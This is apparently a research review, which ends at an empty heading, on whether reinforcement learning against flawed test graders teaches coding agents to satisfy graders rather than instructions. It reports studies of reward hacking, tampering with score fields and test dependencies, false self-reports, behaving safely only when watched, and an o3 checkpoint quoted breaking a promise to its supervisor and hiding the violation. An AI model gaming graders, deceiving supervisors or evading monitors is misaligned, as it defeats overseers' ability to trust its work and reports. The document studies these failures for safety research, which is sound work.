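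One of these tasks is to make the data library pandas warn users that it will stop accepting a certain kind of input. The issue doesn't give the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the project's exact text. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the project's sentence and passed, while four others failed on the wording alone. As in the rounding example, the update favours the attempts that matched the test. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, 30 of 40 attempts made the change requested in the issue and received no reward. The only rewarded attempt had also added a second feature that wasn't in the issue.

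Zhang and colleagues took 20 of the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, removed the faulty checks, and reran the tests. Of the attempts that had originally scored zero, 30% now passed.

When an instruction omits a detail that a narrow test requires, the agent has to get it from somewhere else. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 doing this on a Django task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter at around that version, and continued, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The example shows that an agent can use knowledge from outside the instruction to predict what a hidden grader checks. It doesn't show that flawed tasks taught the model to think this way, because GPT-5.2 was already a finished model when it attempted this benchmark task.

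An agent trained on narrow tests might therefore learn to work out what the grader checks, or it might learn to work out what the project's programmers would have done, which a new employee would also want to know. Because either is possible, narrow tests alone support the argument less than one might expect from how many there are.

### Outcomes that tests can't reward

The instruction for another task in the Qwen report mentions a "table encoding issue" and refers the reader to a private Slack channel for details. A sensible contractor would ask to see the channel, but an agent in training usually can't ask unless the developers have built a simulated user, a program that plays the person who made the request and can answer questions.

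If nothing in the environment can answer the agent's questions, asking one ends the episode or gets no reply. An agent that then submits no changes scores zero, because collections admit a new task only if the original code fails the tests. Dan and colleagues confirmed that an empty patch fails all 642 tasks in their revised benchmark. An agent also scores zero if it correctly reports that a task is impossible, or stops because it could finish only by breaking a constraint. These responses may fit the instruction perfectly, but they score zero under every test suite the agent might face, so any action with even a small chance of passing has a higher expected reward.

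Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one asks a question, six submit honest patches that fail, and one stumbles on a patch that passes. The GRPO formula gives the passing attempt an advantage of +2.65, and gives the question and each failed patch −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, there is no update, so tasks that really are impossible don't by themselves train the agent to stop asking. The pressure to stop comes from tasks where the agent should have asked but a guess or a hack sometimes works.

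*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that this kind of training could teach agents a general rule of never stopping, and that partial fixes might not undo it. For example, developers might reward an agent for reporting that a repository doesn't exist. But if every such task reveals the problem within a few steps, the agent may learn to give up early or not at all. The companies that sell training environments may also reward different ways of going back to the user, which would leave persistence as the only behaviour they all reward. The author calls this speculative and has no direct evidence about the quality of simulated users.

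Real users can supply some of the missing signal. The Qwen Team used a model to label 535,737 rounds of conversation between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, based on whether the engineer's reply approved or rejected the assistant's work. It then trained one model to favour the approved behaviour and another by ordinary imitation. On benchmark tasks that the models failed to solve, the approval-trained model scored 26.5% higher for communication than the imitation-trained one. This was preference training on recorded conversations, not outcome-based reinforcement learning.

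### What models learned in flawed environments

Of the groups that audited tasks for flaws, only Zhang and colleagues also studied how the flaws affected training. Two other studies trained models in environments with known flaws and recorded how the models behaved.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used four "vulnerability games". IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes them:

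- In context-conditional compliance, models received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. They learned to behave safely when the style resembled a test, and unsafely otherwise.
- In audited self-grading, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were rare, they learned to say yes regardless.
- In proxy metric gaming, the reward for a summary depended on how many word sequences it shared with a reference text. Models raised the overlap at the expense of quality.
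- In reward tampering, models submitted code inside a data object that also contained a score field, and learned to change the score.

Self-grading comes closest to a conflict between an instruction and a grader, because the instruction asks the model to report on its answer while the reward depends largely on what the model claims. In self-grading and conditional compliance, models found the exploit by chance and training amplified it. In summarisation, the exploit earned reward from the start. Both patterns fit the earlier point about actions the agent never tries.

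According to the abstract, the exploits transferred to other tasks "in structured but limited ways", and in several cases they were more persistent when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than by imitating another model. IBM Research's article compares the exploits to general skills, which is a stronger claim. The abstract only partly supports premise 5, that the tendency carries over to new tasks.

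Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned classic grid puzzles into text. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which training optimises, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the designers want it to complete laps. They used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. Their observed reward rose to about 22 and their hidden reward ended near 0, although completing laps would have earned about 50.

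Absent Supervisor has a short path through a penalised area, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on observed reward and 25 on hidden reward. Before training, all four models scored near the floor on both measures with no such gap, though models that can barely play have little opportunity to show one. Training opened the gap, but in this case it also improved hidden reward, which measures what the designers cared about.

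Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, showing the agent more of its own history, and adding a bonus for varied output, but none of these changes helped. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. The researchers attribute the failure to the models' early competence, which led the models to find a rewarding route quickly and never try the better one.

The training prompts didn't state a goal, so the study tests reward against hidden intent rather than against an instruction. An agent that follows the only signal it gets isn't overriding anyone's request. In Absent Supervisor, an agent that attended to the grader would take the short path only when the supervisor was away. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models settled on the shortcut before they found a policy that depended on the supervisor, which looks more like habit than attention to the grader.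 Stating the goal does seem to matter, because when they told a much larger model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 without any training.

### How far better graders help

If faulty graders cause the problem, developers can repair them, and the repair doesn't have to be perfect. In the rounding example, the best policy switched to following the instruction once the visible tests determined the grade in fewer than half of the conflicts. Cleaner data also seem to produce better agents. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 512 audited tasks, it scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than the same model trained on original tasks of matching difficulty. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, gave no such gain because it left in the flawed tasks that were changing the model.

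The Qwen Team monitored the agent's behaviour during training as well as checking its final code. The monitor searched each attempt for suspicious actions, such as downloading the original fix, and penalised them. Reviewers added new patterns as the agent found new tricks. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40% to 61%. However, the same monitor both penalised the tricks and measured them, so the figures can't account for any it didn't recognise. They also don't show whether the agent stopped looking for shortcuts or learned which ones the monitor penalises.

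Adding tests doesn't always change an agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. An agent trained with these tests passed them only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more often than one that wasn't. The new tests covered just over a quarter of the tasks and training was short, so longer training or broader coverage might have a larger effect.

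More capable agents can also find gaps that weaker ones miss. Rajan showed models the tests and part of the real fix, then asked them to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of 49 tasks, and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 58% of them, averaged over three runs. Even after Dan and colleagues' repairs, attacks of this kind worked on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro. Because these models were asked to cheat, the results measure agents' ability to find gaps rather than how likely they are to look for them unprompted.

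Dan and colleagues saw agents find gaps without being asked to. One model copied solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those solutions held up once the researchers blocked GitHub. With the network closed, some agents altered the stored copies of software packages that the tests relied on, or supplied forged versions. These changes didn't appear in the submitted patch, so the researchers began grading each patch in a fresh container.

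*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as agents improve, and that graders must improve with them. This is plausible, but agents don't have every advantage, because better models also help developers find flaws. Rajan's automated repair wrote working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data, and a team of attacking agents failed on all 61 tasks of a science benchmark.

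As an agent improves, the tasks it learns from change. Once it solves a sound task every time, that task no longer affects its updates. Flawed tasks make up a growing share of those it still fails, as Zhang and colleagues' 74% suggests. Their 9-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing from the flawed tasks because it couldn't pass them. A stronger agent might pass some by guessing the unstated requirements or by remembering them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI treated this as a sign that the model had seen information about them in training. In reinforcement learning, a pass earns the same reward whether the agent guessed the requirement or remembered it.

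## Why training could produce a general habit of looking to the grader

When an agent passes the pandas task by matching the project's exact warning text, the update could strengthen several tendencies. The agent may get better at recalling how pandas warnings are worded, more inclined to copy a project's existing style, or more likely to ask what a hidden test will check. All three earn the same reward on this task, but only the last would help with an unfamiliar grader, such as a language model marking an essay. Premise 5 holds only if training favours that habit over the narrower ones.

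### How reward selects among motives

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model as a way to compare such possibilities. It treats an agent's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that make certain actions more likely in certain contexts. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever trash is in view. In the model, a pattern gains influence when the actions it promotes earn reward and loses it when they don't.

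Some of these patterns are motivations, which make the agent more likely to take whatever actions it believes will bring about a particular result. That result can be as modest as closing every open bracket, so an agent can have motivations without a long-term goal.

The model uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to predict which motivations training will strengthen. For a coding agent, the graph starts with the agent's actions, which affect how many correct tests pass, how many mistaken tests pass, and how highly a reward model rates the work. Those results determine the reward, which determines how much influence the pattern behind the actions will have once developers deploy the agent. That influence has further effects, such as long-term power. The graph also has side branches, such as a copy of the reward in a log file. The copy goes up when the reward does,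 but an agent that edits only the log file gains no influence.

One can judge a motivation to pursue X by finding X on the graph and asking whether pursuing it would increase the motivation's later influence. An agent that wants to pass the correct tests does well on most tasks, but one that also passes the mistaken tests and scores highly with the reward model does better. Likewise, if disobeying instructions sometimes scores higher, a motivation to obey is less "fit" than a motivation to obey except in those cases. How much less depends on how often such cases arise and how much reward is at stake.

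Where disobeying sometimes pays, an agent that does what the instruction asks falls short of the maximum reward, but three quite different kinds of agent could reach it:

| What drives the agent | Where instruction and grader conflict in training | With an unfamiliar grader |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the instruction asks | Follows the instruction and loses reward | Follows the instruction |
| Getting reward | Acts on the grader | Tries to work out what this grader rewards |
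| A long-term aim that reward serves | Acts on the grader | Does the same, unless something else serves the aim better |
| A patchwork of narrow drives | Acts on the grader | Depends on which drives the situation triggers |

Redwood Research groups reward-seekers with other "fitness-seekers", agents that want either influence in deployment or something that directly causes it. One might care about how strongly training reinforces each separate action, and another about being deployed. These differences help predict whether an agent would try to seize power, but they matter less for premise 5, because all of these agents have a reason to attend to the grader during training. Premise 5 would be false if training produced the patchwork instead.

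The case against the patchwork is that widely applicable patterns get more reinforcement. Suppose developers add a new type of task to the training set. A patchwork agent has no drive suited to it but may still know what would score well. Attempts that use this knowledge earn more reward, so training strengthens the tendency to use it. Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, works similarly. The model learns grammar and general facts as well as particular passages, because general knowledge helps it predict many texts.

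The argument is weaker if the training set has few types of grader. If developers used only test suites and a single reward model, an agent with one drive to pass tests and another to score well with the reward model would earn nearly all the available reward. Training would then do little to produce a more general drive. Such an agent could still follow the tests over the instruction in thousands of coding tasks, and it would return 2 in the rounding example. Its behavior would differ from a reward-seeker's only when it met a grader unlike those it had trained on.

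### Adding up small pushes

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, turns this reasoning into a mathematical toy model. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two types. In some attempts the agent reasons about how its work will be graded and acts on its conclusions. In the others it relies on ordinary skill at the task. If p is the chance of grader-directed reasoning, s is its success rate, and l is the success rate of ordinary skill, the expected reward is

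R = p s + (1 − p) l.

The model writes p as a sigmoid, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so that p stays between 0 and 1 while training moves z up or down. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a related analysis, the update to an option's score is the option's probability times its advantage. The advantage of a grader-directed attempt is s − R, or (1 − p)(s − l). Multiplying by p gives the push on z:

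p(1 − p)(s − l).

If grader-directed attempts succeed 30 percentage points more often, the push toward them is about 0.003 when they make up 1% of attempts (p = 0.01) and 0.075 when they make up half (p = 0.5). The same advantage therefore has about 25 times as much effect once the habit is common.

Meanwhile, the agent gets better at the task. In the model, s and l are also sigmoids, and each success rate improves in proportion to how often the agent uses that route. At p = 0.01, ordinary skill gets 99% of the practice. If l catches up with s, the push on z disappears, and if l overtakes s, the push reverses. On a single task, grader-directed reasoning can win if it starts with a large advantage and ordinary skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves fast enough with little practice. *Physics of RL* calls this speed of improvement "learnability".

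Training on many environments changes the result, because a lesson learned in one can carry over to others. An environment is a task, or a family of tasks, with its own grader. If C_ij is how much a lesson in environment j affects environment i, the change in z for environment i is

dz_i/dt = α Σ_j C_ij p_j (1 − p_j)(s_j − l_j),

where α is the learnability of the habit. In the simplest case there are N identical environments, a lesson has its full effect where the agent learned it, and a fraction c of that effect reaches each of the others. The push is then K = 1 + (N − 1)c times as large as in a single environment. With 100 environments and c = 0.2, K is 20.8, which raises the push at p = 0.01 from 0.003 to 0.062. That is nearly as strong as the push on a single environment where the habit already appears in half of all attempts.

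*Physics of RL* defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments needed for grader-directed reasoning to dominate by the end of training. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the higher the critical diversity. In the essay's simulations, the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

With α set to 1, p changes at a rate of K p²(1 − p)²(s − l), the same form as Rad and colleagues' equation for a grader that makes mistakes. While p is small, 1/p therefore falls at a rate of about K(s − l). The habit takes over only if 1/p falls nearly to 1 before ordinary skill closes the gap between s and l. If p starts ten times smaller, 1/p starts ten times larger, so K must be about ten times larger too.

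For example, suppose grader-directed attempts succeed 60% of the time and ordinary attempts succeed 30% of the time at first. Suppose also that all the learnabilities are equal, the habit transfers completely between environments, and skill doesn't transfer. The critical diversity is then about 120 environments if the habit initially appears in 1 in 100 attempts, and about 1,200 if it appears in 1 in 1,000.

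The essay also simulated environments that differed from one another, with more transfer between similar ones. The same relationship appeared in three arrangements of the environments. However, the author rescaled each arrangement to make the results comparable, so the slopes of the lines are meaningful but the number of environments isn't. It is also unclear what counts as one environment in a real training set. Golubev and colleagues' 7,249 GitHub tasks all had the same kind of grader, so the agent may have learned much the same lesson about graders from all of them.

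The author calls several of the assumptions strong and unrealistic. Real attempts don't divide neatly into two types, and a single number can't capture everything involved in reasoning about a grader. The effects of training in different environments may not be additive. The model also assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help grader-directed attempts, although an agent that has worked out what a test checks still has to write the code. Dropping this assumption would favour grader-directed reasoning, because it would also benefit from improvements in ordinary skill.

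Premise 5 depends most on the assumption that the habit of thinking about graders transfers better than its competitors. *Physics of RL* calls the alternative "local skill", which suggests a trick that works in one place. But a commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with graders. Following instructions transfers widely too, since nearly every task includes instructions. If it transfers as well as thinking about graders does, adding more environments strengthens both habits. The outcome then depends on which habit earns more reward, and so on how often instructions and graders conflict and which habit earns more when they do.

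The toy model supports the claim that diverse training favours a general habit of looking to the grader if that habit increases reward on average and transfers better than the alternatives. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a large training run. The author suggests measuring them first in small models built for the purpose, because too many things change at once in a real run.

### Does the agent need a concept of reward?

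In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into an agent's network during training, and need not be something the agent wants. If a robot gets reward for picking up trash, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. Those computations may have been about trash, and the update does not itself add reward as a goal.

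This is a good objection to the claim that reinforcement learning must produce reward-seekers. It is mostly consistent with the behavioral selection model, in which patterns also gain influence through their effects and many have nothing to do with reward. *Physics of RL* accepts the objection, noting that even an infinitely long training run might produce an agent that has memorised a good action for every training environment and never thinks about reward.

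The remaining disagreement is about what the update can strengthen. A robot that has never encountered the idea of reward can't reason about it, but a language model has read about unit tests, benchmarks and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, and some of its attempts may include thoughts about how its work will be graded. OpenAI's o3 is a documented case of this happening during training. If attempts with such thoughts score higher, Turner's own account implies that the update will strengthen those thoughts along with everything else in the attempts.

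Training could also change what the agent believes its users want. Suppose an agent tries to do what the developers intend and loses reward because it won't write code to satisfy a mistaken test. The update might make it care less about the developers' intentions, or it might teach it that the developers want mistaken tests to pass. Either way, the agent would then satisfy the test, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases by counting how often it sides with tests. But if a developer explained convincingly that the test was wrong, the agent with the mistaken belief should change its behaviour, while a reward-seeker would continue as long as it expected the test to set the score.

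### The cost of thinking about the grader

Reasoning about graders takes time and tokens that an agent could spend on the task. The reader of *Physics of RL* who brought up arithmetic also argued that the model should account for this. If reasoning about graders depends on ordinary skill anyway, the agent may do better by improving that skill directly.

If thinking about the grader reduces the reward by k, for example because the developers penalise long reasoning, the push on z becomes p(1 − p)(s − k − l). Training then reinforces the habit only where it raises the success rate by more than k. On an easy task with sound tests, the habit barely raises the success rate, so training would discourage it. On a task with narrow hidden tests, guessing what they check may be the only way to pass. Such penalties would therefore tend to produce an agent that thinks about graders selectively.

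Efficiency could favour a general habit of looking to the grader, since one habit that works everywhere might reach the same score with less learning than a separate skill for every environment. The agent also may not need to reason about the grader every time. Redwood Research notes that a model can store the results of most such reasoning and behave as though it wanted a high return. For instance, an agent might run the visible tests first by reflex and think about hidden ones only when something looks odd. This would avoid most of the reasoning, but it would also make the agent harder to distinguish from one with only reflexes.

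### What the model brings to training

Both the behavioral selection model and the toy model depend heavily on what the agent is like before reinforcement learning starts. The Countdown-Code experiments showed that when two models get the same reward for cheating, sometimes only one learns to do it. Mallen and Shlegeris expect many current models to finish training without adopting some hacks that would have earned reward, because the models never tried them. Like the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, their method treats the starting model as a prior, so the fittest motivation is more likely to win but isn't guaranteed to.

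Earlier training could make the agent more likely to follow the instruction. Most text describes people doing what someone asked for, and developers usually train a model to be a helpful assistant before they train it on coding tasks. But text about AI can have the opposite effect. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated two large sets of documents and continued pretraining several models on one set or the other. This technique, synthetic document finetuning, gives a model a belief by training it on documents written as though the belief were true.

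One set of documents described a world in which Claude aims to maximise reward and always hacks when it can. In the other, Claude aims to do what users want and never hacks. Neither set contained examples of hacking. Hu and colleagues then gave the models tasks that invited cheating, such as reviewing a phone while emphasising its strengths. In the largest model, the documents about hacking raised the rate of hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and those about never hacking lowered it to 3.5%. In a separate model, Claude Haiku, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2% and the second lowered it to 2.9%. However, the documents about hacking didn't raise the rate in one medium-sized model.

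The largest model also reasoned privately about maximising reward more often. It did so in 0.5% of its responses before training on the documents, 7.3% after training on those about hacking, and 2.2% after training on those about never hacking. Hu and colleagues think the second increase happened because some of the documents about never hacking described following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. The model trained on those documents hacked less while reasoning about reward more, so good behaviour and attention to reward can increase together.

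Later training removed most of the effect. Realistic training as an assistant brought the worst behaviour, overwriting the test function in Python tasks, back to zero or close to it. But in another experiment, the researchers first trained the models to imitate helpful answers, after which all of them reasoned little about reward. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All the models hacked more afterwards, but those that had been trained on text about Claude hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. The grader was the same for every model, so the earlier text affected the kind of reasoning that reinforcement learning produced.

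These preliminary experiments used far more text about reward hacking than a model would normally see, all of it at the end of pretraining. They are still relevant to Turner's objection because they show that a model can start reinforcement learning with ideas about reward that training then amplifies.

### Path dependence

The order of events can matter as much as the starting point. If an agent tries an obvious hack early in training and a monitor penalises the attempt, the agent may stop trying anything similar and never find a subtler version that the monitor would have missed. The causal graph doesn't represent this history, since it treats selection as if every pattern were available throughout training.

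Geodesic shows how early differences can grow. Take two ways of doing a task that earn the same reward, with probabilities a and b, and let A be their shared advantage over the average attempt. Because each update is proportional to probability, the logarithm of the ratio a/b changes at a rate of (a − b)A. As long as worse options remain, A is positive, so whichever way started out more common becomes even more common relative to the other. With small batches of attempts, chance can also create the early difference, so two runs that start from the same model can end up with different habits because of what the model happened to try in the first few steps.

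Geodesic applies this to motives. In one simulation, two motives produce identical behaviour in training and opposite behaviour elsewhere. Both earn the same reward, so training amplifies whichever was more common at the start. The training curves look the same in every run, regardless of which motive is amplified. Geodesic also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning produced similar results in language models built with mixtures of motives.

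When the rewards differ, the starting point has a less lasting effect. Geodesic also modelled an agent that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and can pass all of them by hacking. If hacking and honest work start out equally likely, the agent learns to hack. If hacking starts out rare, the agent first learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to hacking because hacking earns more reward. In this simple model the agent always settles on the highest-reward option eventually, although a real training run may stop before then.

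For instructions and graders, this suggests that tasks where the two don't conflict strengthen whichever motive the model already has. In an assistant that developers have trained to be helpful, that may well be a motive to do what the user asks. Tasks where they conflict strengthen the motive to follow the grader whenever doing so earns more reward. A small share of conflicts could eventually outweigh the existing motive's advantage, but only if the agent sometimes acts on the grader and training lasts long enough. How often conflicts occur in training and how long training lasts therefore affect premise 5 as well as premises 2 and 4.

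### Signs of grader awareness inside Claude

If training strengthens a habit of thinking about graders, researchers might find traces of it inside a model even when the model doesn't mention graders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety report published with the model in May, describes a search for such traces. The company sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning and recorded the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each. A tool called a natural language autoencoder translated each recording into a short English description, and another model judged whether the description was about a grader or a scoring rubric.

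In about 5% of the sampled episodes, the tool found awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned. Some of these cases came from ordinary code and text written for users. In 0.5% of all episodes, the awareness appeared exploitative, meaning the model seemed to be adapting its work to game the grader. That figure includes episodes where the prompt did mention grading.

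Anthropic doesn't treat these as precise rates. The autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up details, and the classifiers can misjudge the descriptions. The 5% figure could also be too low, because the search covered only a small fraction of each episode. A model that suspects it is being graded during training is correct. The suspicion supports premise 5 only if it affects what the model does.

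Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, examines grader awareness in more detail. It focuses on coding environments, which Anthropic had grouped by how easily an agent could exploit a model-based grader. Awareness was much more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness appeared almost only there. Digital Applied's (2026) analysis of the card reports that about 24% of training episodes in high-risk environments showed hidden awareness, and 6% showed the exploitative kind. These figures cover a narrower group of tasks than the 5% for Opus 4.8, so they don't show that the newer model thinks about graders more.

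In one case, a coding agent found the reference solution in a project's Git history, and the task did not prohibit using it. The agent chose to match the reference and explained the choice in its visible reasoning as ordinary good engineering. The autoencoder's description of that moment was "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'".

Anthropic checked the autoencoder's results with a simpler method. It compared the model's internal activity on pairs of sentences, such as one about an assistant writing code and one about an assistant writing code that will be graded. The difference gives a direction associated with grading. Activity aligned more closely with this direction in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones, and within the high-risk environments it aligned most closely in the episodes the autoencoder had flagged. This makes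 it less likely that the pattern was an artifact of the autoencoder.

The most direct evidence about training comes from comparing checkpoints. In the high-risk environments, ordinary awareness, exploitative awareness, and references in the model's written reasoning to guidelines that weren't in the task all increased during training. Anthropic ran these tests on a somewhat different version of the model and doesn't assume that the final version developed the same way. The comparison also can't show whether conflicts between instructions and graders caused the increase. Attention to tests can grow simply because running them catches mistakes, as in the earlier example with eight attempts.

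Anthropic tested whether grader awareness had any effect by steering the model, which meant suppressing the internal representation of that awareness while the model worked. This changed how the model communicated in coding environments. The company concluded that grader awareness caused some learned behaviour in the high-risk environments, mainly superficial habits of communication, and saw no reason to think it significantly harmed the model's alignment. However, steering is imprecise. In related experiments on Opus 4.8, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested increased misbehaviour, but most of the control tests, which suppressed unrelated directions, also increased it to a smaller degree.

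Two explanations fit the uneven distribution of grader awareness. The model may have learned separate habits of thinking about graders in certain coding environments and nowhere else. Or it may be a general reward-seeker, which might show the same pattern because it would gain most from thinking about graders where they are easy to exploit. Anthropic also found less grader awareness in deployment settings, but this fits both explanations, since deployment might not trigger a narrow habit and a reward-seeker might detect no grader to satisfy there. Distinguishing between them requires changing what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same.

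## Evidence from OpenAI's o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader but kept the tasks the same, to distinguish a general reward-seeker from a model with narrow coding habits. They used four checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused training run, before o3 had any safety training. Two other studies used checkpoints from the same run. All three compare earlier and later checkpoints, so any real difference between the checkpoints comes from the training in between.

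### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning to change a model's beliefs about its grader, a method Hu and colleagues had used with documents about reward hacking. Adding a sentence to the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may not believe it, or may take it as a sign of being tested. The model picks up the belief during finetuning, so the task it later attempts doesn't have to mention the grader's preferences.

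Implanting a single belief in a model gives an ambiguous result. Suppose a model reads thousands of documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, Python's one-line way of building a list, over for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too and be trying to please them. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility "belief transfer" and saw it in early trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model wrote comprehensions because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply.

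Their solution was to implant two opposed beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

where f is a feature such as using comprehensions, ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader and D is the other party. The first term is how often the feature appears in code from the copy that believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. The second is how often it appears in code from the copy with the opposite beliefs. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that cared about neither party would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

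For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. When a rate starts near 0% or 100%, even a strong effect may change it by only a few percentage points.

The experiment used four "authorities" that a model might try to satisfy: the grader, the worldwide community of developers who use AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law. EU law was a control, since a model has little reason to think about it while coding. The experiment also used three style choices: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or letting the program fail. None of these choices makes code more correct, so an agent that had only learned to pass familiar tests would have no reason to change its quotation marks after reading about a grader's preferences. The experiment therefore tests premise 5, that the tendency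 carries over to new tasks. It doesn't test premise 3, because the model can learn what the grader wants from the documents.

About 4,600 documents supported each claim. One is the script of a training video in which an engineer explains that code with comprehensions passes 96% of the grader's quality checks. Another describes an invented company meeting at which a manager cites OpenAI's chief executive on the importance of double quotes. The researchers excluded any description of an AI model acting on these preferences, because the model being trained might simply have imitated it.

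### The gap over the course of training

Three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions make 36 finetuned models for each checkpoint, or 144 in all. Højmark and colleagues gave these models 14 coding evaluations. Four were the main ones:

- Short Python Tasks asks for small functions.
- Agentic Coding sets programming exercises in a working environment with tools.
- Ethical-Dilemma Coding combines a moral question with a coding task.
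- Broken Promises Coding makes the model promise not to use a tool that it needs.

The other ten put a small piece of code in a situation with a temptation to misbehave, such as filing a safety report for an airline whose sensor readings all exceed the legal limit. In all 14, the researchers assessed only the style of the code.

Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the grader's advantage over each of the other three authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. If training had simply made the model more responsive to what it had read about anyone's preferences, those gaps could have grown too.

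The average conceals a good deal of variation. For each evaluation, the researchers estimated the probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one:

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python Tasks | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Broken Promises Coding | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |
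| Ethical-Dilemma Coding | 17% | 89% | over 99% |
| Agentic Coding | 66% | 81% | 60% |
| Average of all 14 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Of the 30 comparisons with the grader in the ten added tasks, 20 were above 95%. On Ethical-Dilemma Coding, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. The evidence of growth is weak on Agentic Coding, the main evaluation that most resembles the work in this report, with an agent editing files and running code. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that these two settings may prompt less reward-seeking, or that the model may recall the documents less often in them.

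The probabilities also look more certain than they are. They account for random variation in the model's answers but not in the finetuning, and each rate comes from a single finetuned model. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller open model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other. That is reassuring, but the five runs used an older recipe, and any two of them shared more than 80% of their documents. The pairs without the grader also showed some change. The estimated chance that users gained on EU law was 98%, though the change was small.

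### Promises and false reports

The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice with more at stake. New documents describe situations in which a constraint prevents an agent from completing its task. In one set, the grader rewards the agent for finishing anyway and hiding the violation, while OpenAI's leadership demands that it admit failure. The other set swaps what the grader rewards and what the leadership demands.

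The finetuned models were then tested on Broken Promises Coding. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish the task, and it needs administrator rights to use the tool. A supervisor grants the rights only if the model promises never to use the tool.

| | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
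|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke the promise before any finetuning, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Both copies had read that somebody important demands honesty. The late checkpoint kept breaking the promise about as often when that person was said to be OpenAI's leadership, but almost stopped when it was the grader. The early checkpoint became more honest after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both made honesty more salient. Later training therefore seems to have made the model both less responsive to the leadership's wishes and more responsive to the grader's.

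In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls the documents about the leadership and considers reporting that it can't finish. It then reasons that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, and decides to make the promise and use the tool anyway. It writes, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, and most are harder to follow.

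The same pattern appeared in Log Falsification, where reporting figures honestly to a regulator has bad consequences for the model. The difference between the two sets of beliefs was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The promise is the study's closest example of a conflict between an instruction and a grader, because the supervisor's condition works like a stated constraint on how to do the job. Whether the late checkpoint respected that constraint depended mainly on what it thought the grader rewarded. Premise 4 predicts this behaviour, but the experiment can't show that conflicts during training produced it.

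### Models trained to cheat

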